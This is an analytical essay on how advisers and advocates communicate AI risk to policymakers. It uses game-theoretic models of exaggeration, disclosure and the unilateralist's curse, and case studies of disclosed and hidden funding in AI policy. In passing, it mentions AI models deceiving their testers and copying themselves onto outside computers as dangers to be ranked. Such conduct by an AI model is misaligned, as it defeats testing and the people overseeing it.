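Suppose an adviser wants a decision-maker to treat a risk as 0.1 higher than it is. If she took his figures at face value, he would report a risk of 0.2 as 0.3. She can foresee this, so she subtracts 0.1. But then he has to say 0.4 to get the 0.3 he wants, and she ought to subtract 0.2. He always adds back whatever she subtracts, plus another 0.1, so no discount is stable and he cannot convey exact figures to her.

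He can still give her rougher information. Suppose he tells her only whether the risk is below or above 0.3. When he says "below", she sets precaution at 0.15, the average of the risks from 0 to 0.3. When he says "above", she sets it at 0.65. If the risk is 0.25, he wants her to set precaution at 0.35. If he truthfully says "below", she sets it 0.2 lower than he wants, and if he falsely says "above", she sets it 0.3 higher. He therefore tells the truth, because two messages don't let him exaggerate by only the small amount he would like.

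Let θ be the risk, a the precaution she chooses and b the extra precaution he wants. Each person's loss is the squared distance between a and their ideal precaution, which is (θ − a)² for her and (θ + b − a)² for him. She initially considers every value of θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The cut-off between the two messages, x, then follows in four steps.

1. Her best response to "below x" is x/2, and her best response to "above x" is (1 + x)/2.
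2. When the risk is exactly x, he must be indifferent between the messages. If he preferred one of them, he would also send it when the risk was slightly on the other side of x, and it would be false.
3. His ideal at that point, x + b, must therefore lie halfway between her two responses, so x + b = x/2 + 1/4.
4. This gives x = 1/2 − 2b.

With b = 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3. With b = 0.25, it is 0, so no risks fall below it. If b is 0.25 or more, he would sound the alarm whatever he knew, so she learns nothing from him and acts as if he had not spoken.

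The less the adviser and the minister differ, the more messages the adviser can use. By the same reasoning as in the third step, each interval must be 4b longer than the one below it, so three messages are possible only if b is less than 1/12. At b = 0.05 he can use three, with cut-offs at about 0.13 and 0.47, and at b = 0.01 he can use seven. Because the intervals get longer as the risk rises, a cautious adviser is least informative about the largest risks. At b = 0.05, a minister who hears the most serious of the three warnings can't tell a risk of 0.5 from a risk of 0.95.

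Crawford and Sobel proved that messages take this form under much more general assumptions. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and gave a new proof, so the theorem stands. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under further assumptions, that before the expert learns anything, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages.

The adviser also suffers from not being believed. With b = 0.1 and two messages, the decision-maker's average loss is about 0.031 and his is 0.041. If he could bind himself to report the exact risk, and she knew it, her loss would fall to 0 and his to 0.01, about a quarter of what it was. He gets no extra precaution on average in either case, because she isn't fooled, so his temptation to exaggerate only makes her decisions less accurate.

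### How well this fits advice about AI

The result changes when the minister can only grant or refuse a licence. She would refuse if the risk were above 0.3, and her adviser would refuse if it were above 0.1. Suppose he says "refuse" whenever the risk is above 0.1. If she initially thought every risk from 0 to 1 equally likely, she should follow his advice, because the average risk when he says "refuse" is 0.55. She will then refuse some runs that she would have licensed, those with a risk between 0.1 and 0.3, but she can't identify them because he would never admit that a run was one of them. If she initially thought every risk from 0 to 0.4 equally likely and anything higher impossible, the average would be only 0.25, and she would ignore him and grant the licence. A bare recommendation from someone known to be cautious therefore works only on a listener who already thinks large risks are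 quite likely.

Crawford and Sobel also assume that the listener knows exactly how far the expert's aims differ from hers. An open advocate tells her this, but an adviser who poses as neutral may get away with an exaggeration she doesn't think to correct. The open advocate is at a disadvantage because disclosing his aims makes his unsupported figures less useful. He can make up for this by giving her evidence she can check, an option Crawford and Sobel leave out of their model.

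Their expert knows the true risk, but nobody knows the true risk from AI, and an adviser who wants to seem competent may hide his ignorance. Backus and Little (2018) found that, in their model, checking an expert's facts afterwards is never enough to make him say "I don't know", though honesty became more feasible once they took into account how difficult the problem was. AI advisers may find it easier than most to admit ignorance, because a minister who has seen her experts' estimates range from 1 to 50 per cent already knows that the question is hard and has less reason to mistake the admission for incompetence.

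The minister can also learn more from a biased adviser through longer exchanges, additional experts and contracts, which Krishna and Morgan (2018) list in *Cheap Talk*. In a model with two perfectly informed experts, Krishna and Morgan found that consulting both never helps if they are biased in the same direction and always helps if they are biased in opposite directions. The minister would therefore learn little from a second adviser who also wanted more precaution than she does. She would do better to hear from an official who wants the run to go ahead, perhaps someone responsible for medical research.

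Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that even a single adviser who wants to exaggerate every danger can credibly rank them, because he can't move one up the ranking without moving another down. If he says that models are more likely to deceive their testers than to copy themselves onto outside computers, a decision-maker can give that comparison more weight than his estimate of either probability.

Finally, advisers sometimes face a penalty for misreporting. *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk* (Kartik, 2003) adds a second kind of message, which carries a penalty if falsified. The results approach those of the original model as this penalty becomes small. An adviser who signs and publishes his estimate, with the reasoning behind it, risks more by inflating it than one who mentions a number in conversation.

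### Exaggeration that helps a treaty

Crawford and Sobel's minister would make the right decision, by her own standards, if she knew the truth, but governments facing a shared danger might do too little even if they understood it. Each government benefits from the others' efforts whether or not it makes any itself, so each is tempted to stay out of a treaty and leave the work to the others, which economists call free riding. In that case, making governments overestimate the danger might bring them closer to doing enough.

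*Information Manipulation and Climate Agreements* (Hong and Zhao, 2014) models how exaggerating climate damage affects whether countries join a treaty. In the model, only news media or environmental groups know whether the damage will be moderate or huge. Countries use their reports to revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the standard formula for how far evidence should change an opinion), then decide whether to join. When the damage is moderate, the media overstate it, more countries join, and the world is better off. When the damage is huge, countries don't fully trust the warning because they know the media exaggerate, so fewer join than if the media were always honest.

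Hong and Zhao therefore conclude that exaggeration did good, in hindsight, if the damage was moderate. Before the extent of the damage is known, the effect of exaggerating is ambiguous, because the gain if the damage is moderate has to be weighed against the loss if it is not.

Whether exaggeration helps can depend on how much damage governments must expect before they will sign a treaty. In an invented example, the damage will be either 2 or 10, with equal probability, and a treaty would be worth having in both cases. Each government is tempted to free-ride, so none will sign unless it expects damage of at least 5. If the media report honestly, governments sign when the damage is 10 but not when it is 2. If the media always report 10, their reports carry no information, so governments expect the average, 6, and sign in both cases. But if governments won't sign unless they expect at least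 7, honest reporting still leads to a treaty when the damage is 10, while always reporting 10 never does, because governments still expect only 6.

In both versions, governments expect damage of 6 on average whether or not the media are honest, so exaggeration can't make them more worried overall. It makes them more worried when the damage is small and less worried when it is large. Whether this helps depends on how worried they have to be before they act.

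In his blog post *Information manipulation a good idea?*, the economist Jayson Lusk objected to the article. He asked how anyone could know that exaggeration would produce the right amount of action instead of diverting resources from better uses, and how people would respond to the next campaign once they learned of the exaggeration. Hong and Zhao's second verdict partly answers the question about trust, since the countries in their model know from the start that the media may exaggerate. Lusk's question about the right amount of action is harder to answer, because a campaigner who wants to correct for free riding must know both how bad the danger is and how far governments will fall short.

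Hong and Zhao replied by email that they had explained why media exaggerate and had not recommended it. They added, in the part of the email that Lusk published, that media bias is the only equilibrium in their model. The invented example shows how this can happen even when exaggeration does harm. If governments believed every report, media that learned the damage was 2 could report 10 and get a worthwhile treaty. The media would be tempted to do this every time, and governments would foresee it. If governments needed to expect damage of at least 7 before signing, there would never be a treaty. Like Crawford and Sobel's adviser, the media would do better if they could commit to honesty before learning the facts.

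The article was soon misreported. In *Media bias and the climate issue* (2014), Hong and Zhao complained that a magazine had summed it up as "Academics 'Prove' It's Okay To Lie About Climate Change". Mises Wire's *Exaggerating the Damage Caused by Climate Change* quoted the abstract but omitted the words "ex post" and stopped before the sentence describing the overall effect as ambiguous. The critics' reading did have some basis, because Hong and Zhao's conclusion listed "information manipulation" alongside taxes and quotas as a way to deal with free riding.

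A treaty to slow down AI would also invite free riding, since a country could be safer because of other countries' restraint while its own companies pressed ahead. The model fits AI poorly in other ways, since its countries are all alike, whereas a few countries, above all the United States and China, lead AI development. Park (2016), in *The Strategic Manipulation of Asymmetric Climate Conflicts*, considers countries that climate change would harm unequally, and finds that a scientist's alarming messages can leave the alarmed country worse off while the other benefits. Something similar could happen if a frightening report persuaded one government to halt its training runs and its rival carried on.

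The model also assumes that the media know the truth and want what is best for the world. Advocates who warn about AI don't know the true risk, and some may have other motives. Lusk cites research by Jo Swinnen and colleagues, who argue that organisations competing for donations may slant what they say about policy to raise money. The amount of exaggeration that suits fundraisers would match the amount that corrects for free riding only by chance.

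The argument also doesn't apply to the minister's adviser. He says 40 because he thinks she is too willing to accept risk, which is a separate problem from free riding. Even if she were ignoring the harm to other countries, he could ask her to count it instead.

### What silence reveals

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most models of advice into two kinds. In one, people can say anything without penalty. In the other, people can withhold evidence but can't fake it. The paper traces the second kind to articles published in 1981 by the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. Advice about AI includes both kinds of statement. Nobody can verify that an adviser really puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent, but others can check the transcripts of a test in which a model deceived its testers.

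Someone who can't fake evidence might still hide inconvenient evidence. Grossman and Milgrom showed that hiding it fails if everyone knows the person has it. Suppose a scientific panel has measured climate damage on a scale from 0 to 1 and wants governments to cut emissions more than they would choose to. The panel would like to publish high findings and withhold low ones.

1. Before they hear anything, governments expect damage of 0.5. A panel that finds less than 0.5 would like to stay silent and leave them expecting 0.5.
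2. Governments know that the panel has an answer and would publish a high one. If it is silent, they conclude that the damage is below 0.5, and they now expect 0.25.
3. A panel that has found 0.4 therefore does better to publish. Only a panel with a finding below 0.25 would still keep quiet.
4. Governments can work this out too, so they take silence to mean a finding below 0.25 and expect 0.125. The reasoning repeats until the panel has nothing to gain by hiding any finding.

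Economists call this "unravelling". Vosooghi and Caparrós (2022), in *Information disclosure and dynamic climate agreements*, model the UN's climate panel as one that learns the true damage only with some probability and otherwise has nothing to report. They assume that it can't fabricate findings because others would catch it and its reputation would suffer. Governments can't tell a panel that knows nothing from one that is hiding a low finding, so the panel can sometimes keep a low finding to itself.

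Let t be the threshold below which the panel hides what it knows. When governments hear nothing, either the panel is uninformed, which has probability 1 − θ and leaves them expecting 1/2, or it is hiding a finding, which has probability θt and implies average damage of t/2. A panel that has found exactly t must be indifferent between publishing and silence, so what governments expect on hearing nothing must also equal t:

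[(1 − θ) × 1/2 + θt × t/2] / [(1 − θ) + θt] = t

The solution is t = (1 − 1/θ) + (1/θ)√(1 − θ). If the panel learns the truth half the time (θ = 0.5), t is about 0.41. A panel that finds 0.45 will publish even though governments had expected a higher figure, because they would expect only 0.41 if it stayed silent. A panel that finds 0.3 will say nothing. The threshold falls to 0.24 when θ is 0.9, and to 0 when θ is 1.

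As the panel becomes better informed, the threshold t falls steadily, but the chance that the panel is hiding something, θt, rises before it falls. This chance is about 21 per cent when θ is 0.5, rises to 25 per cent when θ is 0.75, and then falls towards zero.

Vosooghi and Caparrós tested whether a panel that always knows the truth could mislead governments more subtly, by delaying a finding that the danger is low or by reporting it so unclearly that policymakers might miss it. Neither tactic works in the model. Governments take delay as a sign that the news is reassuring, and they know how clear the report is, so the panel publishes clearly and at once. A real minister is easier to fool, because she may not realise that an unclear report contains a reassuring finding.

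In AI policy, an evaluator who wants more caution is tempted to leave out the tests that a model passed, and a company that wants a licence is tempted to leave out those its model failed. To guard against this, the minister can find out which tests they ran and treat a missing result as evidence against the position of whoever left it out. She could also require them to register each test before running it, so that nobody could later pretend there was no result. Vosooghi and Caparrós similarly suggest that governments would want the panel to be as well informed as possible and could help by funding research.

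Decision-makers can also be misled by suspecting that any gap in a report hides good news. A government that read the gap in the UN panel's 2007 sea-level projections this way would have overlooked a danger that scientists couldn't yet measure. AI evaluators often can't measure what matters most, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, so many of the gaps in their reports won't be attempts to hide anything. Vosooghi and Caparrós also assume that governments always do less than they should, so the panel in their model always wants more action. People who think ministers are already too frightened of AI would reject this assumption, and an evaluator who agreed with them would hide alarming results rather than reassuring ones.

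### When each advocate decides alone

All three models have a single source of information. In reality the adviser is one of many people warning about AI, and if a minister catches any of them lying, she may stop believing the rest. The break-even calculation for a lie covers one liar at a time, so it leaves out the probability that somebody in the group will lie.

In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) study groups in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. For example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia in the mid-nineteenth century. Thomas Austin, a landowner, did so in 1859, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm", and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. The others' restraint didn't prevent this, because one person underestimating the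 harm was enough to cause it.

The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions. Armstrong (2016) explains in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less. Similarly, the person who takes a step that all the others rejected has the highest opinion of it, and that opinion is probably too high.

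Suppose a certain lie about AI risk has a true value of −1, meaning that on balance it does harm. Each advocate estimates its value with a random error, drawn from a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tells the lie if the estimate comes out positive. An advocate gets this wrong only if the error is greater than 1, which has a probability of 16 per cent. In symbols, if V is the true value, N the number of advocates and F(z) the probability that an error is below z, the chance that at least one of them lies is

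P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

With V = −1, F(1) is 0.84. The chance that none of ten advocates lies is 0.84¹⁰, or about 0.18, so the chance that at least one lies is about 82 per cent.

| Number of independent advocates | Chance that at least one tells a lie worth −1 | Chance that at least one tells a lie worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% |
| 20 | 97% | 37% |

These advocates are unselfish, and their estimates aren't biased towards lying. Each is right about this lie 84 per cent of the time, but a group of twenty still almost always ends up telling it.

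The model assumes that advocates judge independently, and this is the assumption that fits AI advocates least well, since many of them know one another and read the same essays. If the ten formed two groups, and everyone in a group made the same estimate, the chance that somebody lies would fall from 82 to 29 per cent, though several people would then tell the same lie at once. The model also assumes that advocates are as likely to underestimate the value of a lie as to overestimate it. If they overestimate it by an average of half a unit, perhaps because they badly want to be effective, the chance that a given advocate lies rises to 31 per cent, and the chance that at least one of ten does rises to over 97 per cent.

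Advocates who understand the unilateralist's curse can correct for it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how high an estimate should be before someone acts on it, assuming that the values of possible actions also follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If two people are able to act, each should do so only if their estimate is above 0.54. If four are able to act, the threshold rises to 1. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, emphasises that the curse isn't a flaw in agents as such. This is true of agents who make the correction, but an adviser who has just thought of a lie that could prevent a catastrophe may not consider why nobody else is telling it.

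Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would become less willing to act alone. They could share their reasoning, defer to laws and customs that discourage acting alone, or hold a vote and abide by it. Somebody who disagrees with the group can keep their own opinion while acting as the group decides.

A person planning a lie will find most of this difficult. A vote on whether to deceive the minister reveals the plan to everyone present, and any of them could warn her. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote should perhaps include everyone the decision affects, which would include the minister and the public, who are unlikely to vote to be deceived. Deferring to custom is much easier, because advisers already have a custom against giving false figures.

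The principle can require people to keep quiet, which is awkward for those who value candour. In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most of the people with access to them presumably thought this would do harm, so if he had imagined a vote among them and followed the result, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues accept that it is "not at all clear" that following the principle would have made history go better. But they suggest that successful mavericks may be more memorable than failed ones, and that a wider vote might have favoured Ellsberg. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay written in reply, emphasises their admission.

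The mathematics applies equally to lies and true statements. If blunt warnings about extinction did more harm than good, the same formula would predict that somebody would give them anyway. An argument from the curse against lying in particular needs a separate reason to think that most lies to ministers do harm, such as the loss of trust when the lies are exposed.

It also works in reverse when one person can spoil what a group is doing. Suppose ten advisers agree to tell the minister 40, and the lie would do good, with a value of +1. Each adviser estimates that value with the same random error as before, and tells her the truth if the estimate is negative. The chance that at least one of them does so is again 82 per cent, so even a beneficial lie would probably not last.

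## Influence that hides its source

An adviser who gives up lying because a colleague might expose him can still get other people to tell the minister what he wants her to hear. If he pays each of three small organisations that sincerely fear an AI catastrophe to write to her, and keeps quiet about his part in it, nobody has told her anything they believe is false.

She starts by putting the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. Suppose an independent organisation is three times as likely to send her a worried letter if the run would end in catastrophe as if it wouldn't. By Bayes' rule, one letter should raise her estimate to 25 per cent, two to 50 and three to 75, so she refuses the licence. But if the adviser had fifty organisations to choose from, he could have found three worried ones whether or not the run was dangerous. If she had known this, she would have learned almost nothing from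 the number of letters and kept her estimate near 10 per cent.

She could still have learned from the arguments in the letters, because she can check an argument without knowing who paid for it. So anonymity isn't always wrong. Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay defended the proposed American constitution under the name "Publius", and readers could judge the reasoning for themselves and see that the name was a pen name. A hidden source does more harm when people rely on who is speaking, or on how many others agree, and don't suspect that the source is hidden.

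Hidden influence also harms the public, because voters can't ask whether a minister listened to people who stood to gain unless they know who those people were. Secrecy makes trust harder to win too, since it strengthens the resistance to power-seeking that Richard Ngo describes.

When somebody secretly pays a group or an online personality to speak, the audience misjudges the speaker's motives. When somebody pays for staff in a government office, the officials there know the staff but may not consider who selected them, and outsiders who deal with the office may not know about the payment. When a company or donor organises a campaign that looks spontaneous, legislators misjudge how many people care about the issue.

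### The fellows in Washington

In October 2023 Politico reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) reports that three senators leading the work on AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. A fourth, Richard Blumenthal, had a fellow who came directly from OpenAI. Critics feared that the fellows would draw Congress's attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrain companies now.

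Much of the influence that Lazzaro calls covert was publicly documented. Open Philanthropy had advertised the fellowship publicly, with a deadline in September 2021, and said that fellows in Congress would help draft legislation. Its website lists $2,869,940 for the 2022 fellowship and names all 15 fellows with their hosts, including Heinrich's office. The award dates from January 2022, but the page is undated, so it doesn't show when the public could first read it. Nobody on the list worked for Rounds, Young or Blumenthal, whose fellows presumably arrived later. A senator's constituents are also unlikely to see a list on a funder's website unless they already know to look there.

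By 2023 a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, was running the fellowship. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, answered the criticism in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the project independently of Open Philanthropy from the start, that Horizon took no policy positions, and that fellows and their hosts decided what to work on. Horizon also turned down donors who seemed to want specific policy outcomes. Asked about fellows from AI companies, he said some former employees of those companies were quite critical of them. One fellow had helped run a programme unrelated to AI, the government's provision of free Covid tests and masks.

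These answers deal with a donor who gives orders, but a donor who chooses people with the same concerns doesn't need to give any. Open Philanthropy designed the original programme for people interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology, which it called one of its own top priorities. A fellow who sincerely worries about those effects will raise them without being asked. However, host offices interviewed the fellows and chose whom to take, so no senator had to accept one.

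Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, thinks fellows should not work on policies in which their funder has an interest, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Publishing names can't resolve that objection. Open Philanthropy did have a connection to the industry, because it committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. A senator could respond by giving the fellow other work, or by having someone with different funding check the fellow's policy work.

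Horizon is still recruiting for posts that begin in 2027, according to a Rutgers job listing, but its funding has become harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a list compiled from tax filings, shows that Good Ventures gave $11.8 million in 2023. Good Ventures is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, Open Philanthropy's main funders. In 2024 the two largest gifts, about $10.9 million together, came from the National Philanthropic Trust and Vanguard Charitable. Both hold money for individual donors and pass it on at the donors' request, so naming them doesn't reveal whose money it was.

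Some other groups worried about AI disclosed less. In *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, Matsakis (2023) reported that the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute had met two dozen lawmakers and news outlets were using its polls. Its founder, Daniel Colson, said anonymous donors from technology and finance had funded its launch. A legislator who read this could be wary of the institute, but she couldn't tell whether its donors had invested in a particular AI company, for example. The co-founder of another new group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Matsakis he was funding it entirely himself.

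### Super PACs and paid influencers

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but must report its donors. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation of AI, raised $50.3 million in 2025, according to NOTUS. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, his wife, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports from the group's election filings that it gave $10 million to each of two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission, in the second quarter of 2026.

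The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advert by American Mission that promoted Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress, as a "MAGA warrior". It mentioned his support for investing in technology to "defeat China" but never explicitly mentioned AI. Voters could look up who had paid for the advert, but they couldn't tell from watching it why the donors wanted Gober elected.

The funding of Build American AI, an offshoot of Leading the Future, is harder to trace. Citation Needed notes that this kind of nonprofit doesn't have to disclose its donors, though federal data show that the group had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (October 2025) reported that Build American AI would run adverts for federal rather than state regulation.

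In May 2026, a WIRED article by Taylor Lorenz described Build American AI's work with online personalities. *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network* (2026), published by The Tech Oversight Project, says the group used contractors to court "left-of-center" influencers, and that the resulting adverts on TikTok and Instagram did not disclose who was behind them. The Tech Oversight Project campaigns against large technology companies, and its charge of deception is an opponent's interpretation of one magazine's reporting, not a finding by a court or regulator. Its headline also says that OpenAI and Palantir fund the network, but NOTUS names individual donors, Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, rather than the companies.

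If the reporting is accurate, the influencers' followers have a stronger complaint than the voters who saw Gober's advert. People follow an influencer partly because they think her opinions are her own. They might also find a left-leaning influencer more convincing when she agrees with the AI industry, because they wouldn't expect her to.

Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* criticises both sides. Build American AI built a mailing list mostly through paid adverts, presented it as evidence of grassroots support, and did not address Transformer's questions about the campaign. Public First Action, on the other side, said it was fighting "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor was Anthropic, then worth $380 billion. Because the group had named Anthropic as a donor, people could at least see that the slogan was odd.

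### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

The California case shows that a sponsor can be on the public record and still surprise the people it approaches. On 9 January 2026, Common Sense Media (2026), a children's advocacy group, and OpenAI announced their support for the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a ballot measure that merged their two competing proposals. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state filing signed on 22 January, lists the campaign committee as "Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition, sponsored by OpenAI".

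The coalition then asked child-safety organisations to endorse a set of policy proposals. Some of them said they did not know OpenAI was behind the coalition, according to Futurism and Gizmodo, which both rely on reporting by the San Francisco Standard. Futurism adds that these organisations found out only after signing on, and calls the coalition a front group founded by OpenAI's lawyers.

OpenAI's interest mattered because the measure affected the company's legal position. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, said the measure would limit families' ability to sue, and that at least seven families were already suing OpenAI over suicides and psychiatric hospitalisations linked to ChatGPT. EPIC had joined other groups in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, and its view of the text is open to dispute. But a child-safety group that knew who had sponsored the proposals would have read the parts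 about lawsuits more carefully.

OpenAI has not hidden its support for the Act in general. In a later statement backing another California bill, it cites its work on the Act as part of its record on youth safety. The complaint is that the coalition didn't tell the groups about OpenAI's support when they were deciding whether to lend their names. The filing doesn't resolve the complaint, because few people look up a coalition's registration before replying to an email about protecting children.

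### When paying for expertise is ordinary

Defenders of the fellowships can fairly say that Congress needs the help. A 1970 law, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, lets nonprofits pay for fellows in government, and other programmes have long placed scientists there. In its call for applicants, Open Philanthropy noted that 100 congressional offices had wanted the 30 fellows one of these programmes offered in 2019. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* announces the 2026 placements of 15 technologists, who advise on AI among other subjects. Without such fellows, officials might depend more on company lobbyists. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022.

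But a lawful and common practice can still mislead somebody. We would need to know several things about a particular arrangement to decide whether it is covert.

- Did the person it was meant to influence know who was paying before she relied on it?
- Could the public find out without already suspecting something?
- Who chose the speaker or fellow, and who can end the funding?
- Did the fellow work on decisions that affect the funder, and did the office know of the connection?
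- Would the arrangement still have worked if everyone had known about it?

A senator who interviews a fellow from a programme with a named funder probably knows the answer to the first question, and the fellow is just as useful to her once she knows it. Her constituents get less satisfactory answers. If the groups' account is right, the California coalition did badly on the first and last questions, since some of the groups might not have signed had they known who was behind it. The adviser's three letters do badly on all five questions.

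### The charge of regulatory capture

Even people who state their interests openly can still be suspected of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for instance by getting rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups.

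Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Dario Amodei published a long statement against what he called "inaccurate claims". He said that Anthropic supported startups and American leadership in AI, according to the summary in 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. Fortune (2025) covered the statement and a defence of Anthropic by the investor Reid Hoffman.

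Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks, by then out of office, repeated the charge on a podcast in August 2026. On the same podcast, the investor Gavin Baker said that people he trusted had heard Amodei suggest that Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Amodei responded to Baker's second-hand account on X.

Anthropic's replies don't show that it has nothing to gain from regulation, and no large AI company could show that. A rule could help Anthropic by burdening its rivals or by requiring what it already does. Anthropic could also lose, because a government that took its warnings seriously enough might stop it from training new models. So it isn't clear whether regulation would help or hurt it overall. Its commercial interest is also no secret, since everyone knows that it sells AI.

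Sacks is a venture capitalist, and the donors to Leading the Future also have money at stake. Having an interest in a claim doesn't make the claim false. If it did, Anthropic's claim that the danger is serious and its opponents' claim that it isn't would both be false, which is impossible. An interest is a reason for the minister to check what someone says, for instance with people who have the opposite interest.

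She can also examine the proposed rule separately from the warning. Sacks's charge would be more plausible against a rule that made every startup buy an expensive licence than against California's SB 53, which mainly binds leading developers such as Anthropic. Even if Anthropic had designed a rule to hurt its rivals, the danger it warned about could still be real, and the minister would then need a better rule to address it.

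### What each person should disclose

Most of these objections would lose their force if people disclosed a few facts to the right person at the right time.

1. **Advisers** should state on the first page who pays them, who asked for the advice, and what they would like the minister to do.
2. **Offices with funded fellows** should publish each fellow's funder, previous employer and areas of work on their own websites, and keep fellows away from decisions that directly affect the funder.
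3. **Coalitions** should name their main sponsor, and whoever drafted their proposals, in the first message to a possible member.
4. **Paid influencers** should say in the post itself who ultimately paid, not just which contractor hired them, and whether the client approved the wording.
5. **Groups that claim public support** should say how many supporters they recruited through paid adverts.
6. **Companies** that propose a rule should estimate what it would cost them and what it would cost smaller competitors.
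7. **Nonprofits** that advise officials should name the original donor rather than the fund that passed the money on.

The last of these needs an exception for donors who have good reason to fear reprisals. A group could withhold such a donor's name but say that it is doing so, and tell officials whether the donor owns shares in any AI company.

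## What experiments and past warnings show about exaggeration and candour

People who want advisers to be honest often add that exaggeration backfires, because listeners find out and stop heeding warnings. If that were always true, advisers would never have to choose between honesty and results. Formal models give some reason to expect it, since a minister who knows her adviser inflates his figures will discount them. But real listeners may not notice the exaggeration, or may forget it, and researchers have tested only parts of the claim.

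### What people do after false alarms

Weather warnings are useful evidence because forecasters issue thousands of them and everyone soon learns which ones were right. In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants repeatedly chose whether to salt a town's roads or risk ice, after seeing a forecast of the overnight low temperature and advice from a decision aid. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* reports that 354 people took part. False alarms made participants only moderately less willing to follow the advice, and warnings worked best when they included the probability of freezing.

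If the roads don't freeze, a definite forecast that they would was wrong, but a mild night is no reason to distrust a forecast that gave a 30 per cent chance of freezing. Experimenters who ran a similar game found that flat instructions to take precautions were more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because of their false certainty. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation had most of the advantages of both. An open advocate does much the same when he tells the minister that the risk is 10 per cent and that he would refuse the licence.

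Salting an imaginary town's roads is very different from sheltering from a tornado. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Dan Sutter compared false-alarm rates across the United States from 1986 onwards and found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where the recent local rate was higher. Simmons told The Christian Science Monitor, in *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, that reducing false alarms has merit even though forecasters then miss more storms.

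Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found no such effect when they surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false-alarm rate nor its number of warnings predicted whether residents took protective action. Residents had little idea of the actual rate, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. In an earlier survey, people also misjudged the local rate, but the actual rate did predict how they responded. Simmons and Sutter's casualty counts have the advantage of not relying on what people say about themselves. But casualties depend on many things besides whether people took shelter, and a statistical model can allow only for those that somebody has measured.

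Even a clear cry-wolf effect would count against honest warnings as well as exaggerated ones, because both produce false alarms. An adviser who correctly puts a risk at 10 per cent should expect nothing to happen nine times out of ten. A minister can tell honest estimates from exaggerated ones only over many cases. Suppose an adviser gives the same estimate for ten separate training runs and all ten go well. The chance of that would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, if each run carried a 10 per cent risk, and 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent, if each carried a 40 per cent risk. A minister who kept records would therefore have good reason to doubt an adviser who had said 40 per cent, but little reason to doubt one who had said 10. If she remembered only the ten warnings and not the estimates, she would distrust both advisers.

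### Scientists who recommend policies

Some advisers keep their recommendations to themselves because they fear that taking sides will make people doubt their facts. John Kotcher and colleagues tested this fear in the summer of 2014. As a co-author explains in *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?* (The Conversation), they asked more than 1,200 American adults to read the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. Some versions only gave information, while others urged particular policies.

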